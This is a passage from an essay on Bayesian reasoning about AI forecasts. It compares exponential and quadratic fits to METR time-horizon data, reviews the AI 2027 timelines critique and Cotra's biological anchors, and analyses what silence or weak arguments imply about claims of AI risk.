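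Even if no starting probability is canonical, some are worse than others. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research was badly wrong, and someone who starts at 10<sup>−15</sup> would need about 50 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Between such extremes, the writer suggests that people with rival models agree in advance on earlier events that would move them all in the same direction. If a forecaster publishes her likelihood ratios separately from her prior, a reader who started at 1% can use the ratios without accepting her prior of 50%.

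## Choosing between curves fitted to few points

A forecaster can publish a likelihood ratio only if her model gives the data a definite probability. Many models of AI progress don't do this at first, because they specify only the kind of curve that some measure of ability follows, such as steady doubling. The forecaster then uses the data to work out how steep the curve is.

Someone who picks whichever curve passes closest to the past data will always prefer more flexible curves. A straight line is a quadratic with its curvature set to zero, so the best quadratic fits at least as well as the best line. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can pass through all of them, even if the points are random.

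Bayes' rule uses the marginal likelihood instead. This is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over the settings its adjustable numbers, or parameters, could have had:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) × P(θ | M) dθ

Here D is the data, θ is a setting of the parameters, and P(θ | M) is how plausible that setting was before seeing the data. A flexible curve may fit very well at its best setting, but the average also includes the settings that fit badly, and a flexible curve has more of those. It resembles the vague model that spread its probability over ten outcomes and so gained little support whichever one occurred.

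METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares ways of fitting curves that show how each AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Giving every system its own slope must fit the known results at least as well as making them all share one. But the shared slope was best at predicting results on groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fitting.

Extra flexibility can still be worthwhile when there are enough data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that a shared curve that could bend predicted left-out tasks better than a straight one. A trend over time has much less data behind it, with only one point for each system.

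### Six systems and two curves

METR uses the success rates to calculate each system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values, among others:

| System | Release | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
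| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 | 58 to 170 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

If horizons double at a steady pace, their base-2 logarithms lie on a straight line when plotted against release date. If the doublings are speeding up, a quadratic that bends upwards should fit better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a quick way to compare the two. For curves fitted by least squares:

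BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n the number of points and k the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better, and exp(ΔBIC / 2) roughly equals the Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods.

| Curve | k | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.466 | −11.74 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.306 | −12.47 |

The difference is 0.73, so the Bayes factor is exp(0.364), or about 1.44 in favour of the quadratic, which is about half a bit of evidence. The closer fit multiplies the odds by 3.5, and the penalty for the extra parameter divides them by √6. Someone who started with even odds should now give the quadratic a probability of 59%.

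On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 153 days throughout. On the quadratic, the doubling time falls from about 220 days in March 2023 to 112 in November 2025. The two curves almost coincide at the data points and then separate quickly:

| Date | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 30 hours | 91 hours |
| End of 2027 | 156 hours (four working weeks) | 1,690 hours (ten working months) |
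| End of 2028 | 825 hours (five working months) | 48,000 hours (24 working years) |

The quadratic's forecasts are also far less certain than the line's. If horizons scatter around the true curve by about a third of a doubling, the 95% range for the end of 2027 is about 70 to 340 hours for the line and about 30 to 90,000 hours for the quadratic.

### How easily the answer changes

BIC is an approximation for large samples, and here there are only six points. A fifth-degree polynomial has six parameters and passes exactly through all six points. Its RSS is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so BIC ranks it above every other curve. Yet the polynomial predicts that a system released in early February 2026 would have a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second.

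BIC also leaves out prior expectations about curvature. In the fitted quadratic, the growth rate rises by about 0.6 doublings a year each year. Suppose a reader's prior for this number is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and she again takes the scatter to be a third of a doubling. The marginal likelihood then favours the straight line by a factor of 1.3. With a standard deviation of 4, it favours the line by a factor of four, because more of her prior falls on curvatures that fit badly. With a standard deviation of 1 and a slowdown ruled out in advance, it favours the quadratic by a factor of 1.4.

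The result is just as sensitive to the data. This table recalculates the BIC estimate after one or two changes:

| Values used | Bayes factor for the quadratic |
|---|---|
| The six values as METR gave them in January | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 at the bottom of its interval | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 at the top of its interval | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each 20% lower | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 added, at 12 hours | 13 |
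| Opus 4.6 added, at 7 hours 11 minutes | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6 added at 12 hours, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each 20% lower | 3.9 |

The 20% cut corresponds to a correction METR made on 3 March 2026, when it fixed a mistake in its statistical method. The mistake had flattened the fitted curves, which raised recent systems' horizons. The fix lowered some of those horizons by as much as 20% and changed older systems' horizons less.

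METR produced both figures for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. The lower one excludes the tasks METR has made public. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are real and that the gap shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. So the table's strongest evidence for acceleration depends on how one system did on a few optimisation problems.

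METR's tasks are too short to measure the more recent systems, whose results should have settled the choice between curves. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had people's actual times for only 5 and estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated. The latest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian still had no newer entry to plot in October.

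The quadratic reaches this 16-hour ceiling at the end of April 2026, when the line is at about 10 hours. The curves therefore differ by a factor of only 1.6 when the measurements become unreliable. By comparison, METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone extends more than a factor of two above its central estimate.

### The start date as a hidden parameter

METR's published trends are all straight lines on the logarithmic scale, but they begin at different dates. The last column extends each one from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours.

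| Systems released since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Each line has two parameters, but choosing where it begins sets a third. Anyone who uses the 89-day figure is claiming that progress had one rate before 2024 and another afterwards. That is a line with a bend, which needs a starting level, two rates and a date for the bend. Someone who tried several start dates and kept the one they liked should count the date as a parameter too. Leaving GPT-4 out of the six values above likewise shortens the doubling time from 153 days to 118.

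The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% for GPT-4, though neither model had changed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range that the best systems moved through in 2025. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over a few months. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the main contributors to the original research, partly supports this view, saying that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

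There may still have been a real change around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to companies devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is too large to keep multiplying. If so, the 89-day doubling time is temporary, and extending it to 2030 will greatly overestimate progress.

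Nguyen and Fithian found another possible cause in the scale. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes nine months later. A trend line starting in 2024 covers most of this easier range, which could make progress look faster than it was. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

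Ignoring the recent pace has also misled people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who works at METR recalls that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after publishing predictions for the year, the forecaster already found the ones about software engineering "much too conservative".

### S-shaped curves

Growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-shaped curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted such a curve to METR's older data and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

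Putting those errors directly into the BIC formula, with 15 systems and one extra parameter, gives odds of about forty million to one in favor of the S-curve. That number is meaningless, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On their scale, a 20-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, whose whole horizon was under ten minutes. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't rigorous, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make their own forecast.

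But their simple curve did imply a forecast. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the older tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August, so a curve with its inflection in June should level off at roughly three to four and a half hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and eleven days later METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon is too high for that curve even at 7 hours.

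Ge and colleagues' preferred account is harder to test. It multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for the "reasoning" that companies began to train into their systems in 2024. It puts the first curve's inflection point in November 2024 and the second's in June 2026. On this view, each new technique sustains growth for a while, so growth will look exponential only as long as researchers keep finding new ones. A slowdown after June 2026 would support this account, but METR's tasks can't currently measure one.

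METR avoided S-curves because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. When all the data come from the lower half of an S-curve, small changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, compares four shapes on the newer data: steady doubling, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. It scores each shape on how well it predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores barely differ. But the levelling-off curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. A METR researcher objected that some of these shapes wouldn't fit the systems from before 2023. Repeating the analysis with those systems included brought the scores even closer together.

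### How an assumed curve can drive a forecast

The *AI 2027* forecasters had to choose a curve for their April 2025 timelines model. It estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods starts from the 80% time horizon, the length of task a system completes four times out of five, which was then 15 minutes. It calculates when the horizon will reach a threshold, which Lifland set at ten years of work and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half.

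The model gave a weight of about 45% to a faster-than-exponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is:

T(n) = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>n−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

T(n) never exceeds 45 months for any n, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in June 2025 in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Growing from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten years of work takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds raises that to about 52 doublings, which still take only 45 months.

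The forecasters replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which argues that the speed of doubling depends on how capable systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the objection. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last ever since the horizon was 15 nanoseconds, the first would have taken about 16 years, and all of them together about 160. But the reply also shows how much the forecast depends on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as certain. With 8%, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

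titotal also fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030, when the other was at a few months. The critique ends with six curves that someone could defend by choosing which points to trust:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
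| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A simple accelerating curve fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's steady doubling since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| An S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique and that it would have been at home on their own blog.

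The forecasters also accepted some corrections. Their code miscalculated how much AI would speed up AI research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it multiplied the pace of research by 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing this made the median date nine months later. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters paid titotal $500. Their next model dropped a step based on the RE-Bench test, which they agreed had been of little use, and made each doubling 8% easier instead of 10%.

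The AI 2027 forecasters kept the accelerating curve and now think it should have had a probability above 45%. They agree that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for it and rely on two general arguments. The first is that METR measures horizons in human working time, so a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of computing power is enough to build such a system, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The second is that doubling the horizon gets easier as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and noticing mistakes, which are useful in every long project. titotal expects doubling to get harder for current systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short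 jobs than for long ones.

The first argument is sound if such a system is possible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Horizons could double steadily until shortly before the end. Lifland himself expects substantial acceleration to begin at tasks of weeks or months, and admits that their formula speeds up too much at short horizons.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests that much of the dispute is about how closely a curve has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes demands too close a match. With so few data points, a good match can't show that any of these curves is right. A bad match is more informative, and titotal found the mistake in the code because the model matched past data poorly.

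### Averaging instead of choosing

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right doesn't have to choose one. She can work out the probability of an event X under each model and weight it by her credence in that model:

P(X | D) = Σ P(X | M<sub>i</sub>, D) × P(M<sub>i</sub> | D)

Suppose we want to know whether the time horizon will exceed one working month by the end of 2027. If the scatter is again a third of a doubling, the straight line fitted to the six systems gives this a 43% chance and the quadratic gives it 87%. Averaging the two, with 41% of the weight on the line and 59% on the quadratic, gives 69% without assuming that six points settle the shape of the curve. A reader who began with 80% on the line would now have about 74% on it, and her average would be 55%.

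A forecaster combining several curves should average their probabilities rather than their horizons. If one curve reaches infinity, the average horizon is also infinite, even if that curve has a weight of only 1%.

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which introduced the framework that Kokotajlo used for his trillionfold increase in computing power. She estimated the necessary computation using six "biological anchors", each based on a quantity from biology. She made a separate forecast for each anchor and averaged the forecasts.

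The table gives her weights and those of two imaginary readers who disagree with her. The probabilities in the third column are illustrative, chosen so that her weights give about 50%, because her median was around 2050.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 if the anchor is right (illustrative) | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood | 5% | 95% | 10% | 0% |
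| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 90% | 40% | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 30% | 60% | 25% | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to years | 15% | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Computation in all nervous systems throughout evolution | 10% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
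| None of these | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance by 2050** | **50%** | | **65%** | **30%** |

The three middle anchors differ in how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on its performance. The longer this takes, the more computation each piece of feedback requires.

Elena and Farid accept every number in the third column and still end up 35 points apart. No calculation can decide between them, because the weights were not posterior probabilities based on data. Cotra chose hers by judgement and said so. An anchor implies how much computation will be enough to build transformative AI. As long as nobody has built it, the main evidence is that the amounts used so far haven't been enough, which counts slightly against the lowest anchors and hardly affects the others.

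In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because training with quick feedback seemed more likely to be enough, which is a move towards Elena's weights. Another reason was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI to AI that could automate AI research. Her more recent forecast, for the early 2030s, has a somewhat different target, expert-level remote work.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that figures from biology are almost useless for estimating what an AI system needs. If he is right, the first six rows of the table share a mistake that shifting weight among them can't correct.

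## What it shows when proponents offer no argument

Cotra published her anchors and the weight she gave to each, so Yudkowsky could explain why he rejected them. Many claims about transformative AI come with much less support. A reader who looks for the case behind a view may find one of these instead:

- Its proponents have published no argument for it.
- They have published an argument, but a weak one.
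- They say that they have a good argument and won't reveal it.
- Someone with inside information says that the view is true, without giving evidence.

These four observations can have very different likelihood ratios, even though people often respond to all of them by saying that nobody has made the case.

### When silence counts

Let H be the view in question. Suppose that a good argument for H exists with probability a if H is true and b if H is false. (People sometimes find good arguments for false views, so b isn't zero.) If a good argument exists, proponents publish it with probability d. The reader then sees one with probability ad if H is true and bd if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for seeing none is:

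P(silence | H) / P(silence | not-H) = (1 − ad) / (1 − bd)

The table shows the effect on a reader who starts at 50%, with illustrative values of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b.

| Chance that proponents would publish a good argument (d) | Likelihood ratio | Credence in H after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

Silence therefore matters only to the extent that the reader had reason to expect an argument. A good argument would raise her credence to 80% whether d was 0.9 or 0.2, but her chance of seeing one was 45% if d was 0.9 and only 10% if it was 0.2. By conservation of expected evidence, not seeing one should lower her credence much less when d is 0.2.

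Archaeologists use the same formula. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, takes it from the work of Elliott Sober, who asked whether failing to find an intermediate fossil counts against two species having a common ancestor. It does, but usually very little, because few animals become fossils and researchers find few of those. If researchers had a 10% chance of finding a trace that existed, finding nothing would favour absence by a factor of only 1.1. In a careful excavation with an 80% chance of finding a trace, the factor would be 4.6. On a quick walk over the surface, with a 20% chance, it would be 1.2. (All three figures assume that a settlement or species certainly left traces, and allow a 10% chance of a misleading stray one.)

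In the early 1930s, the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause excavated the supposed site of the biblical city of Ai. She found no Middle or Late Bronze Age remains, except possibly a few sherds. Their absence convinced many scholars that the conquest of Ai described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. The coelacanth fossil record, by contrast, ends 66 million years ago, yet people found living coelacanths in the twentieth century.

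Historians have a stricter rule for written sources. *The Argument from Silence* (2024) quotes two conditions from the historian Gilbert Garraghan: a writer's silence proves that something didn't happen only if the writer would certainly have known about it and would certainly have mentioned it. Under Bayes' rule, silence can be evidence without that certainty, but it amounts to proof only when a mention would have been certain. Wallach reports that the philosopher Timothy McGrew showed that an argument from silence can be arbitrarily strong, because the likelihood ratio grows without bound as a mention becomes certain. McGrew also thinks that such arguments are usually weak in practice, since a surviving document might omit an event for many reasons.

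For an argument about AI to reach the reader, someone also has to write it down and publish it, and she has to come across it and understand it. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance, d is about 0.41, and silence lowers her credence only from 50% to 42%.

She also has to look. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, points out that seeing no bear tracks around his cabin is not evidence that no bear came if he never checks the snow, or if he checks but is staying with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. In the formula, d is then zero.

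### Silence on both sides

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove a general version of this result. They don't assume that there is at most one good argument. Their reader is unsure how many exist, and they impose three further conditions:

1. The more good arguments for H there are, the more probable H is, or at least it is no less probable.
2. The more there are, the less likely she is to have found none.
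3. If she knew how many there were, whether she had found any would tell her nothing more about H.

Finding no good argument must lower her credence in H if the first two effects are real somewhere in the range she considers possible.

The obvious objection is that the same theorem applies to the opposite view. A reader who has found no good argument that AI will kill everyone may also have found no good argument that it won't. If the probabilities are the same on both sides, the two missing arguments cancel out. Eva and Hartmann accept that ignoring one side is usually a mistake, but they make an exception when a person has no view about possible arguments on the other side. They also consider the philosopher N. R. Hanson's claim that the only way anyone disproves the existence of green goblins is by pointing out that there is no good reason to believe in them.

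Unlike with green goblins, there could be good arguments on either side about AI catastrophe. Someone might show that a training method reliably produces safe motives, for example. But one side's silence can be stronger evidence than the other's. Suppose that people who worry about AI would publish a good argument 90% of the time, and people who don't worry would do so only 20% of the time. If neither group has published one, a reader who started at 50% should move to about 28%, compared with 25% if she had considered only the worried group.

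### How disclosure can unravel

How likely someone is to speak depends on what she expects her audience to conclude from her silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how strong this effect can be.

A hypothetical seller has a product whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. She knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. She can stay silent but can't lie, and she wants buyers to think the quality is as high as possible.

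1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their evidence, so they show it.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2. A seller with a 3 therefore shows her evidence too.
3. Only 1 and 2 remain, with an average of 1.5, so a seller with a 2 speaks up.
4. The only sellers left have a 1. Buyers can infer the worst from silence, and they are right.

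If this applied to AI, a research group that published no evidence for its forecast would be admitting that it had the worst evidence possible. But the result holds only if the audience can check the evidence, knows the speaker has it, and knows which way the speaker wants to sway them, and if the speaker can show the evidence without expense, effort or risk.

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, dropped the assumption that the audience knows the speaker has evidence in 1985. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the speaker has a 50% chance of having evidence of it. Someone without evidence must stay silent, and her expected quality is 0.5. Someone with weak evidence can now hide among such people. Let t be the quality at which a person with evidence doesn't care whether she shows it. It must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

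t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5t)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. People with evidence below 0.41 stay silent, and the audience should estimate a silent person's quality at 0.41 instead of 0. The estimate depends on how likely the speaker is to have evidence:

| Chance that the speaker has evidence | Quality below which she hides it, and the right estimate after silence |
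|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

A blogger who predicts AGI by 2030 may never have built a model, so her failure to publish one hardly counts against her prediction. Failure to publish would count more against the same prediction from an institute that had spent five years and a large grant building a model.

### Whether audiences draw the inference

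The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the simplest version of the theory in laboratory experiments published in 2021. One participant saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it from another participant, who then guessed it. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the person who knew the number earned more when the guess was higher.

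Participants usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones, so disclosure didn't unravel completely. Guessers realised that silence was a bad sign but underestimated how bad, so on average they guessed too high. This made hiding a low number profitable, and the people hiding numbers had predicted the guessers' error fairly accurately. Guessers did better when they learned the true number after each round.

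Film studios seem to benefit from the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films that distributors hid from critics before release earned more than comparable films, apparently because some filmgoers didn't infer from the lack of reviews that the films were bad.

In another setting, people often seem to take a failure to deny an unflattering claim as a sign that it is true. Madsen and Yousefi, in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, suggest that this is because a silent person is often torn between what she wants the audience to believe and the need to be accurate. If she would love to deny the claim and doesn't, she probably doesn't believe the denial. This reasoning depends on lying having some downside for her. If she could lie freely, she would deny the claim, so both her denial and her silence would be less informative.

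The guessers in the laboratory learned the true number after each round, but audiences for AI forecasts get almost no feedback on questions such as whether superintelligence will be safe. They may therefore keep giving silent companies too much credit, although they can also make the opposite mistake of assuming the worst about someone who never had any evidence to show.

### Cowen's missing model

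Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how this would happen. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his conclusion that in about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He contrasted this with COVID-19 and climate change, where researchers publish models, others examine the assumptions, and everyone can test the results against data. He didn't think anyone should dismiss the idea, and invited its supporters to "join the discourse of science".

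One forum user was surprised that Cowen didn't mention Cotra's model, Tom Davidson's takeoff model, David Roodman's growth model, or Robin Hanson's earlier models of automation. Davidson's takeoff model, which is separate from his work on starting probabilities, estimates how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Roodman fitted a growth equation to thousands of years of world output and found that it projected infinite output within decades.

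Another user answered that none of these models ends with AI killing everyone. That is correct, so Cowen's complaint has to be assessed in two parts. By 2023 researchers had published formal models of when transformative AI might arrive and how fast the economy might then grow. For the last step, from powerful AI to catastrophe, they mostly had structured arguments. For example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones. A reader can say which premise she rejects, but the probabilities are Carlsmith's judgements.

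A third participant thought nobody should expect a single mathematical model to cover every step. Epidemiologists have equations for how a virus spreads, but have to study the public's response in other ways. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but no equation gives the probability that a government will decide to build a bomb, so people consult experts and run war games. Someone replied that an economist would still want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves, and wouldn't accept a survey of experts as a substitute.

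Cowen did search, so he meets the condition that Stephens sets. But he seems to have searched by asking people he knew, and Cotra's and Roodman's models had both been public since 2020. Either nobody mentioned them, in which case his method was poor at finding what existed, or he thought they didn't count, in which case he had failed to find a formal model of extinction, which is much more specific than a formal model of AI.

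The absence of a formal model of extinction is also only weak evidence against the danger, because an economist can write a model of almost anything. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model has a 60% chance of existing if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it isn't, and that proponents would publish it 90% of the time. Its absence would then lower a reader's credence in the danger from 50% to about 46%. Credence would fall further if such a model was likely to be possible only when the danger was real.

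Cowen has a stronger case if his complaint is that forecasts aren't checked well enough. In 2025 he called titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model "excellent" and thought the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected to treating the critique as proof that they should have. But one of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that a journal would have arranged a careful, independent review before publication, and that few readers of the scenario would see the critique. Because the model was published, titotal could find an error in its code that nobody could have found in a verbal argument. This makes published models more useful than unpublished ones, but a view can be true without a published model.

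### A book that leaves a reader unconvinced

A 2026 exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerned a published argument that some readers found weak. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and thought it hadn't justified its authors' extreme pessimism. He put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, where the authors also work, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that criticising an idea because the evidence for it isn't conclusive is "insane", since the problem then lies in the evidence, not the idea.

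When a reader asked what this meant, Harms gave the example of someone who, before telescopes existed, offered a convoluted argument for a wild idea about the planets. A listener who had given the idea a 1% chance might reasonably stay near 1%. But if anyone asked why she didn't believe it, Harms thought she should say that her prior was low. She shouldn't count the lack of proof as an argument against the idea, because it only describes the arguments she has. Thorstad's complaint about insufficient evidence likewise has force only if the prior is low.

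The reader answered that people who believe such ideas without evidence and turn out to be right are just lucky. His better point was that an entire book by the leading experts should contain the best arguments for their position, so if he found nothing convincing in it, he would count that against the position.

Harms agreed that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis that predicts people will have it. If the claim were that doom is obvious, he said, the present lack of consensus would be a strong reason to reject it. But he thought that doom itself, like the wild idea about the planets, didn't predict that plenty of easy evidence would be available in advance. He offered to put the dispute into mathematics and asked how a Bayesian should update on an unconvincing book.

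The formula for silence needs one addition to cover weak arguments. Keep a at 0.8 and b at 0.2, and suppose the book contains only a weak argument, of a kind that is 1.3 times as likely to be available if the view is true. If the book had a 90% chance of including a good argument if one existed, the weak one lowers a reader's credence from 50% to 31%. A job reference that praises only the candidate's punctuality has a similar effect, because the reader expected the referee to mention something better. If the book had only a 20% chance of including a good argument, the same weak argument raises her credence from 50% to 53%.

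Harms and his critic disagree about both parts of this calculation. The critic expects a book by leading experts to contain their best case, which makes d high. According to Harms's essay, the authors deliberately kept it short and introductory, which makes d lower. But they also published a long online supplement, so someone who has read both has less reason to think a good argument is missing.

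Harms's example of the planets is about a. Before telescopes, nobody was likely to have good evidence of moons around other planets whether or not the moons existed, so a and b were both near zero and silence was almost no evidence against the moons. The danger from AI is only partly similar. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, but people can study training methods and present systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have learned something from them. If a is 0.3, b is 0.1 and d is 0.9, finding no good argument lowers a reader's credence from 50% to about 45%. The critic would then be right that credence should fall, but the drop would be small, which is close to Harms's view.

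But the essay reports that Yudkowsky and Soares call the book's central claim "an easy call". If the call is easy, good arguments for it should be easy to find, and a should be high. A reader who looks hard and finds none should become much less confident that the call is easy. She should lose less confidence in the danger itself, which could be real but hard to prove.

Harms gives another reason why the book can't fully explain its authors' confidence. He says that their pessimism, and his own, comes from many years of failing to find ways to make AI safe. Bentham's Bulldog knows almost nothing of that experience, and Harms doesn't want him to adopt the same confidence without it. This is a fair account of how experts can become more confident than their readers. But a reader still has to ask how likely those failures would be if alignment were merely difficult, or if MIRI had tried the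 wrong approaches. If a small group had an 80% chance of failing even if alignment were solvable, its failure raises the odds that the pessimists are right by a factor of at most 1.25.

### Arguments withheld as dangerous

A proponent may say that she has a good argument but that publishing it would do harm. This is plausible for some claims about AI, since a detailed account of how a system could use biology to kill millions of people might help a human do it. The general argument that training can produce the wrong motives is much safer to publish, so danger is a poor excuse for withholding it.

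Harm from publication is a cost, which the simplest disclosure result assumed to be zero. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that even a fixed cost is enough to stop disclosure from unravelling. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs 0.1, people with evidence below 0.2 stay silent, because publishing would gain them less than it cost. If it costs 0.3, people with evidence below 0.6 stay silent. People with the best evidence still publish in both cases, but they may not when the most convincing argument is also the most dangerous.

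In that case, proponents may be less likely to publish when their view is true. Suppose a dangerous recipe works only if H is true, so people with a good argument publish it 20% of the time if H is true and 90% of the time if H is false. With a and b still at 0.8 and 0.2, the likelihood ratio for silence is 0.84 / 0.82, or slightly more than 1, so silence is not evidence against H. This violates the third condition of Eva and Hartmann's theorem, because whether the reader finds the argument depends on whether H is true as well as on how many arguments exist.

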